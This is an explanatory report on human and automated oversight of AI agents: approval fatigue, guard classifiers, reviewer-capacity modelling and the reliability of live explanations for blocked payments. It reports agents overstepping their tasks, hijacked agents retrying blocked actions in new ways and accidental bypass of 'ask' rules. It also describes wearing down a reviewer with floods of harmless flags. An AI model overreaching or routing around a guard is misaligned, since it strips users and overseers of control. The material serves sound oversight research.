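The participants in the approval study knew their job was to review actions, and half the actions they saw were harmful. People who supervise agents at work usually approve actions in the middle of other tasks and rarely see a harmful one. Better evidence about the $4,800 transfer helps only if the reviewer still reads it after dozens of harmless requests.

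### How people treat permission prompts

The largest dataset comes from Claude Code, a coding agent. In manual mode, it asks the user before running most commands or editing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed.

Users could approve 97% of requests without being careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if 1% were harmful. Users do push back on some of the plans they read, but they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because it is dangerous. A clearer sign of fatigue is that 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

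Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in an independent study, *Let the Agent Do It?*, for which they interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

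Their attention also depended on how a request looked. In the survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This habit would help with a command that deletes a database, but might not help with a $4,800 payment to a regular supplier, which looks routine.

### One dangerous command per session

To test this more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Anthropic also ran its automatic guard on the same commands.

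| | Guard blocked | Guard allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the guard stopped 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 that the guard missed. They blocked about 17% of those that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the guard's rate stayed flat.

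An approval from such a reviewer is almost no evidence that a command is harmless. The testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands, so even if they approved every harmless one, an approval was only 1.16 times as likely for a harmless command as for a dangerous one. The reviewer of the transfer needs a ratio of 3.6.

The company published these results to support making its own guard the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad approval could not damage anything of theirs. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. It may partly reflect fatigue and partly the habits of people who click through 50 prompts.

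An automatic guard is also suited to catching clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the guard missed 17% of 52 real actions where the agent had overstepped, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The tester study gives no comparable false-alarm rate. It also did not vary the evidence on the prompt, so it can't show whether people would have caught more if the prompt had included the user's instruction and stated the consequence.

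Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic guard. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work, and because a language model graded the harm.

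### When the guard returns control to a person

In auto mode, the guard reviews actions in the user's place. When it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm leads to a retry instead of interrupting the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again, according to Anthropic's documentation. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action. If nobody is there to ask, the action does not run and the agent keeps working.

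Few cases reach a person this way, but those that do are hard to judge. Repeated blocks usually mean that the guard lacks some context, such as the fact that a server belongs to the company, and the user should approve the action. But they can also mean that a hijacked or overeager agent keeps trying to do something the user doesn't want. Approval would then allow the harmful action and restart the automatic run.

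The name of the matched rule may not be enough to tell these cases apart. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a user who looks up a blocked action finds the command and a label such as "Data Exfiltration". That label could appear on both a routine upload to a company server and a theft. The earlier blocked attempts would be more informative. Three attempts to reach one internal server suggest a missing setting, while attempts to send the same file outside the company in three different ways suggest that the agent is trying to get around the block.

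A person can also supply facts that the guard never had. Anthropic removes tool results and the agent's own explanations from the guard's input so that planted text and persuasive excuses can't influence it. As a result, the guard can't determine where a value came from. For the transfer, it would receive "pay the supplier" and an account number, but not the email that contained the number. In most of the misses the company examined, the guard detected the danger but wrongly classified something the user had said as consent. The source of each value and the user's exact instruction are therefore especially useful to the person who takes over.

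### Review as a limited capacity

If attention runs out, sending more actions to a person could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulated reviewer whose reliability depends on the number of reviews so far:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per review, to 80% at the 35th and to a floor of 20% at the 65th.

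Turan applied this to 125 proposed agent actions, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or a block. A guard scored each action, and the simulation sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. A dangerous action got through if the guard let it pass or the tired reviewer missed it.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
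|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending more actions to the reviewer helps at first, because the reviewer catches some dangerous ones that the guard would have allowed. But as the threshold falls, the guard sends less suspicious actions, which are less likely to be dangerous and still use up the reviewer's attention. Beyond some point, the added fatigue makes the reviewer miss more dangerous actions than the extra reviews catch.

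This result comes from a model, not a study of people, and Turan states that it follows directly from the assumed fatigue. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers with rest, whereas the testers in the coding study missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. The best shares in the table are therefore no guide to how many flags a real company should send.

In the model, an attacker could wear down a reviewer by surrounding one harmful action with many harmless ones that trigger flags. If the reviewer has a capacity of 25 and the guard flags 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions are enough for the harmful one to get through 40% of the time. If the guard flags only 26% of routine actions, the attacker needs about 100 before the reviewer begins to tire.

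### Reading time and flags per hour

Better evidence usually takes more of a reviewer's time and attention to read. Suppose the 59 flags from the first invented example arrive within an hour, and the reviewer can spend only ten minutes of that hour on them. The table uses the median decision times that Hossain and colleagues measured.

| Screen | Time per flag | Time for 59 flags | Flags that fit into ten minutes |
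|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 16.3 s | 16 min | 36 |
| Exact action | 23.4 s | 23 min | 25 |
| Full log | 38.6 s | 38 min | 15 |
| Ledger | 33.2 s | 33 min | 18 |

The reviewer has about ten seconds per flag, which is less than people needed for the bare prompt. Reviewers would leave most of the ledger unread if it were added without reducing the number of flags. The real total times would probably be higher, because a few slow decisions raise the average above the median.

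Software could do some of the checking first. If it releases every payment whose account number matches the supplier's record, about 19 of the 59 flags remain, close to the 18 that fit.

Nearly half of those 19 would be harmful, so the reviewer would have good reason to read each one. The decisions would also be harder, because the odds of harm start at 8.55 to 10 instead of 9 to 50. To approve a payment, the reviewer would now need evidence that is about 17 times as likely for a harmless payment as for a harmful one. A call to the supplier on a known phone number might be strong enough, but rereading the same email would not be.

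### Fewer prompts did not produce better decisions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared three approaches that either reduced permission prompts or kept them. In the August 2026 study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

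One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model automatically allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the group to decide, including all seven that overreached. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Every action | Automatic review | Users' own rules |
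|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreaching actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreaching actions blocked overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The rules did little because people rarely used them to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left the decision to a later prompt. Users themselves approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. People who objected strongly may have chosen "never" and so had no prompt to refuse, which could explain part of the 67%. But even counting those automatic blocks, the group stopped fewer overreaching actions than people who decided on every action. The difference between the rules and automatic review was less certain, and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple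 comparisons.

Automatic review, the more relevant case for a company with a guard, cut the number of prompts almost by half, and seven of the ten that remained concerned overreach. Participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8 but approved no fewer overreaching actions, so sending people fewer cases was evidently not enough by itself to reduce these approvals.

All three groups saw the same short description of each action, so the experiment did not test combining fewer prompts with better evidence. Eighteen actions are also too few to reproduce the fatigue of a working day. The overreach was often mild. For example, in the group that decided on every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

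### Which actions should go to a person?

Some developers and researchers favor sending people fewer, better-documented cases. Their best evidence is the tester study, in which people added only six catches to the guard's 937. Turan's model also gives reason to think that routine prompts can do harm, if reviewers tire roughly as they do in the model.

Others want a person to approve every consequential action. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22% refused blanket permissions and preferred a prompt each time. A good argument for this is that a guard can detect that a payment is irreversible, but only the user may know whether the instruction was meant to cover it. Anthropic concedes that replacing careful manual approval with its guard is arguably a step backwards. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even after making auto mode the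 default.

The positions conflict less if the company defines "consequential" narrowly. It could require a person to approve every payment to an account it has never paid before, whatever the guard's score. That rule might catch the tenth harmful action in the invented example, which the guard missed. But in the invented payment records, 70 of every 1,000 payments went to new recipients, and a person would have to review each of them. A rule covering every payment would again send reviewers a large number of prompts.

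Claude Code's "ask" rules require human approval for specified commands, even in auto mode. Anthropic warns that these rules match a command as written, so the agent can bypass one by accident by writing the same command differently. A rule for payments could check the account field instead, which would be harder to bypass by accident.

None of these studies tested whether people stay attentive when prompts are rare and carry full evidence. A company could test its own reviewers as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes, by planting known errors in an agent's work and recording whether people catch them. For payments, the software would have to ensure that approving a planted transfer moves no money. The paper also recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and keeping approval away from anyone who benefits from it, so the employee waiting for the supplier's delivery should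 not release the $4,800.

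## Can explanations checked offline be trusted in the live decision path?

In an offline spot-check, an engineer samples past decisions and studies the guard's explanations outside the running system. There is no deadline, so if an attribution looks odd, the engineer can compute it again with more runs, try another method or throw it away. The reviewer of the $4,800 transfer works in the live decision path, which runs from the agent's proposal through the guard and the reviewer to the payment. There, an explanation is useful only if it arrives before the reviewer decides and describes how the version of the guard that blocked the transfer processed the same text.

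### Explanations made for engineers

Companies first used explanations mostly offline. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations. Shapley values were the most common kind of feature attribution, and their readers were mostly engineers checking a model before release. Some loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators also received them. Interviewees said that some explanations were hard to compute in real time. Explanations also often disagreed with what experts expected, they said, so some organisations had an expert review each one before a user saw it. That review is hard to keep in a live system, where the reviewer gets whatever the software produces.

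Newer surveys suggest that practitioners still struggle to check and use explanations. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About three quarters had found them at least moderately helpful, often for understanding data or debugging models. But 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, 38% had trouble fitting explanations into a workflow, and 24% had not tested faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small and probably leans towards enthusiasts, which makes the 24% figure more worrying. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that practitioners who work with text models also see judging explanation quality as a key challenge.

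### What an explanation costs

Computing exact Shapley values for 20 features requires 2^20 (1,048,576) runs of the guard. At 15 milliseconds each, that would take more than four hours, so live systems estimate the values from a sample of these runs.

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) uses sampling to reduce the work of explaining a language model's judgments of loan applications with 21 features. The software adds the features one at a time in random order and records the score at each of the 22 stages. It does this for four random orders and averages each score over five reference cases, which takes 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 runs. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-Guard*, report an average of 58 milliseconds per decision for a guard that checks agents' actions. At that speed, 440 consecutive runs would take about 26 seconds.

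Measured explanation times for text models range from seconds to many minutes. *PLEX* (2025) reports 5.67 seconds per explanation for SHAP and LIME on short sentences, using 256 altered copies of each sentence. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports an average of 22 minutes for SHAP on a language model that predicts court case outcomes.

An explanation computed quickly may also be a poor estimate. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran KernelSHAP several times on the same restaurant reviews, changing only the random seed, which determines which sets of words the software tries. The classifier was BERT, a small model by current standards.

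| Runs per explanation | Time per review | Top five tokens that recur with another seed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.9 s | 0.4 |
| 200 | 3.5 s | 1.1 |
| 2,000 | 33 s | 2.5 |
| 8,000 | 123 s | 3.7 |

With 200 runs, two explanations of the same decision typically shared only one of their five most important tokens. Rankings were less stable for longer texts, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens, far fewer than most business emails contain. An engineer spot-checking a few dozen past flags can use 8,000 runs for each. If the live system uses 200, the engineer will have checked much better explanations than the reviewer will get.

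The time limit is looser for a reviewer than for a guard. Every action has to wait for the guard, so *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard in production at Uber with a target of answering 90% of calls within 100 milliseconds. An attribution is needed only for the flags, and a flagged payment is already on hold. The software can start computing the attribution as soon as the guard flags a payment, and a wait of a few seconds would hardly bother a reviewer who needs half a minute to read the evidence. But at 22 minutes per attribution, the 59 flags in the invented example would take 21.6 hours of computing. If they all arrived within an hour, the company would need 22 machines to keep up.

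Some guards save time by producing an explanation along with the verdict. The smallest version of the guard in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* labels a prompt and its words in about 8 milliseconds, whereas the LIME baseline in the same study needs 1,500 altered copies of each prompt. However, the marked words are not necessarily the ones that determined the verdict.

### Training a model to predict attributions

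A company can also do most of the computing in advance by training a second model to predict a case's Shapley values in one step. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used such predictors for all eight formulations in their study, because payment systems often have only milliseconds to respond.

Their training never needs a finished Shapley value. For each past case, the predictor proposes one number per feature. The software then picks four random sets of features, replaces the other features with reference values, and runs the risk model on each set. As in KernelSHAP, the starting score plus the numbers for the features in a set should come close to the model's score for that set. Training adjusts the predictor to reduce the remaining error:

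error = average over cases and sets S of weight(S) × [v(S) − v(no features) − sum of the predicted values for the features in S]²

The weights are the same ones KernelSHAP uses, and a further penalty pushes the attributions to add up to the whole difference in score. Four sets would be far too few to explain one case with 20 features. But similar cases have similar attributions, so the predictor can combine what it learns from thousands of them.

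The researchers compared the predictions with KernelSHAP values computed from many samples. The predictor and KernelSHAP ranked the same feature first in 90% of cases for the fixed-zero and filtered conditional formulations, 80% to 86% for four others, 63% for the conditional formulation, and 53% for the counterfactual one. At these rates, the longest bar would be for the wrong feature in about 6 of 59 flags at best and about 28 at worst.

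Oliveira e Silva and colleagues consider the predictors accurate enough that differences between the eight displays reflect the formulations rather than approximation errors. That is reasonable for most of the formulations but doubtful for the counterfactual values. The counterfactual and conditional values had the two lowest recovery rates, and they also raised participants' confidence the most. The errors may not have caused that confidence, but nothing on the screen would have helped participants notice them.

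Yang and colleagues trained a predictor for text to imitate careful estimates. It answers in under 50 milliseconds. Its rankings correlated with the careful estimates at 0.61 for restaurant reviews and 0.42 for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. KernelSHAP with 2,000 runs took far longer and reached 0.51 and 0.60, so the predictor did better on the reviews but worse on the other task.

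Preparing the predictor takes a lot of computing time, however. Yang and colleagues found that about 5,000 examples were enough for good performance, but each careful estimate for a restaurant review took about three minutes. At that rate, 5,000 examples would take more than ten days on one processor, and the company would need new ones whenever it changed the guard's model. A predictor also gives the same answer every time for the same case, which can make it seem reliable. But two predictors trained on the same data from different random starting points agreed at only about 0.77, so routine retraining could reorder the bars a reviewer sees even if the guard stayed the same.

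### What 300 clean checks prove

Suppose an engineer takes 300 past flags at random, examines the explanation of each, and finds no fault. If the true share of faulty explanations is p, the chance of that result is:

chance of no fault in 300 flags = (1 − p)^300

This equals 5% when p is 0.99%. The engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%, but can't rule out anything lower. After n clean checks, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 flags with no faults. One fault among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

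The calculation assumes that the engineer recognises every fault. If the engineer misses half of them, 300 clean checks are consistent with a true fault rate as high as 2%. The engineer could miss more than half, since many practitioners in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues did not know how to check quality.

An average over all flags can also hide faults in the cases that matter most. In the invented example, about 15% of flags are harmful, so a sample of 300 contains about 46 harmful ones. Even if the engineer finds no faults among those 46, the fault rate for harmful flags could still be 6.3%, and a misleading explanation for one of these flags could lead to a $4,800 loss. To reduce this uncertainty, the engineer can sample more flags that turned out to be harmful and report their fault rate separately.

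The 300 flags also have to be independent. If 200 of them come from one attacker who sent the same fake invoice to many departments, they amount to little more than one case. Pal and colleagues face a similar problem when they test new rules for Uber's guard, so they keep near-duplicates and messages from the same attack campaign together. That way, variants of one attack can't appear both in the examples that prompted a change and in those that test it.

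Sampling flags cannot reveal the harmful actions that the guard allowed. In the invented example, one in every 941 unflagged actions is harmful. If the engineer examined 300 unflagged actions at random, they would have a 73% chance of finding nothing harmful. They would need to examine about 2,800 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful action.

Finally, the 1% limit applies only to the flags the engineer sampled from. If the company's suppliers start sending invoices in a new format in May, or thieves change their wording, a check of April's flags can't show that the limit still holds.

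### What can change between the test and the live flag

A guard's decisions depend on more than its model. Uber's guard also gets a list of the requests that each agent is meant to handle. When Pal and colleagues revised that list after studying the guard's mistakes, the share of out-of-scope messages it caught in their benchmark rose from 83% to 94%, with the same model. If an engineer uses the current list to explain a flag raised under an older one, the explanation describes a different guard from the one that raised the flag. The model, the written rules and the threshold all need version numbers, and the explanation has to use the versions that produced the flag.

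The text may also differ. Uber's guard has a length limit, and the software rejects the 2.1% of prompts that exceed it without running the model. An attribution for one of those prompts would explain a score that the live guard never produced. Other systems may shorten a long text instead. If the live guard received only the first half of the email about the transfer, but the engineer's copy contains all of it, the offline explanation might highlight "our new bank details" in a paragraph that the guard never received.

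Some guards return different results for the same input. If a guard blocks the transfer in 70% of runs, an engineer who runs it again will fail to reproduce the block 30% of the time. The sampling used to compute the attribution adds more randomness, as the KernelSHAP results show.

Several steps may also come before the verdict. Jev-Guard first chooses one of 73 specialised policies, such as a check for phishing or for a particular privacy law, and then diagnoses the action under that policy. In tests by Hu and colleagues, it chose the right policy about 93% of the time. In the other cases, even a careful diagnosis could be based on the wrong rules. An explanation of only the final step would not reveal this, just as an audit of AttriGuard's judge would miss actions that had already passed automatically.

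In Jev-Guard, a separate step decides whether an action may run, and it uses neither the diagnosis nor the specialised policy, so even a correct diagnosis is not the reason for a block. The researchers sensibly designed it this way because an analyst may need to save a phishing email for an investigation, and recognising the email as phishing should not stop the analyst. The full review takes about 240 milliseconds, so the diagnosis and the decision could easily reach a reviewer in time. But if the screen showed "phishing" next to a blocked action, most people would assume that the diagnosis had caused the block.

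Timing can create the same false impression. *Protect* (2025) describes a guard for text, images and audio that gives its verdict first and its reasons afterwards. For text, the median time is 65 milliseconds to the verdict and 653 milliseconds to the complete explanation. The software acts on the verdict immediately and sends the explanation to a log or, if needed, to a user. A person would hardly notice the 0.6-second delay. The real limitation is that the explanation comes after the verdict, as it does in other guards of this kind.

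### What to log

An auditor who wants to know why someone approved a payment has to reconstruct what was on the screen at the time. Recomputing the explanation later isn't enough, because any of the differences above could change it. For the $4,800 transfer, the log would need roughly the following.

| Record | Contents | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The tool call with the amount and account number | Whether the reviewer saw the exact payment |
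| Guard's input | The text the guard received, after any shortening | Whether the explanation used the same text |
| Guard | Versions of the model, rules and threshold, and the policy it selected | Whether the result can be reproduced |
| Output | The score of 0.91, and the result of every repeated run | Whether the block was stable |
| Explanation | Method, reference case, number of runs, random seed, and version of any predictor | Whether the explanation matches the one tested offline |
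| Other evidence | The supplier's record as it stood at that moment | Whether somebody changed it later |
| Screen | What appeared, in what order and at what time | Whether the explanation arrived before the decision |
| Decision and result | Who decided, when, and the payment request that the bank received | Whether the approved payment was the one sent |

Uber's guard logs its decision, the agent, the version of the rules, the response time and the final outcome. In their study, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues logged the case, the model's prediction, the formulation shown, the person's decision and confidence, and the times. An auditor of a live system needs records of both the system and the human reviewer, linked by a common case number.

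Complete logs conflict with privacy. Uber's routine records leave out the text of prompts and answers, and the company keeps only samples of it, with restricted access and a deletion date. That is sensible for a guard that checks every message, but an auditor could not reconstruct most decisions from those records. A company could keep full records only for the actions that reach a reviewer, which in the invented example are 59 out of 1,000.

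The log should also record how long the reviewer had the explanation open. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that explainability depends on organisations allowing enough time to consider explanations. If reviewers typically decide two seconds after the bars appear, the quality of the bars makes little difference.

### Testing explanations in the live system

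A company can begin with a silent parallel run, in which the software computes an explanation for every live flag but doesn't show it to reviewers. Engineers can then count how many explanations were ready before the reviewer decided, and how many matched a careful recalculation from the logs. This would catch most problems with speed, versions and shortened text without affecting decisions. It can't show that the explanations are faithful, because the live and offline calculations could share the same fault.

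Uber tests new rules for its guard in this way. The new version first processes a sample of live traffic without blocking anything, while engineers compare its decisions with those of the version in use. Pal and colleagues don't count a disagreement as an error, since the version in use may be wrong. To measure error rates, they have a stronger model label messages from live traffic without access to the guard's decisions. An independent review then settles the cases where that model and the guard disagree, and a sample of those where they agree. If the new rules pass, they take effect for a limited share of traffic, and Uber can restore the old ones if something goes wrong. Pal and colleagues report that in production, the guard wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of messages and wrongly allows fewer than 2% across various agents. This is good evidence that silent runs are practical at scale, but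 the runs tested the guard's decisions, not explanations of them.

Planted test cases can check faithfulness, because the engineers know the right answer in advance. For example, they could give a test copy of the guard a rule that blocks any payment with a certain invoice code, then send such payments through the whole path. A faithful attribution should attribute the block mostly to the invoice code. If it highlights the account number instead, the explanation is wrong but plausible, so an engineer looking at ordinary flags could easily miss the error. Engineers can also plant harmful payments to find out which ones the guard fails to flag, since these don't appear in a sample of past flags.

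To find out whether explanations improve decisions, the company has to show them for a random selection of flags and hide them for the rest. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did this in a controlled setting, and accuracy did not reliably improve. A trial on live decisions would also capture the effects of interruptions, time pressure and habit, but it needs a lot of traffic. Suppose adding attributions raised the unsafe approval rate from 10% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 200 harmful flags with attributions and 200 without. At nine harmful flags per 1,000 actions, that means about 44,000 actions.

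Planted payments, like those that can test reviewers' attention, could supply the harmful cases much faster. They would have to be realistic, and rare enough that reviewers don't start to expect them. Neither Pal and colleagues nor *Protect* reports a trial of this kind. Until a company has run such a trial, it could keep attributions in the engineers' tools, where a wrong attribution wastes some of an engineer's time but doesn't release a payment.
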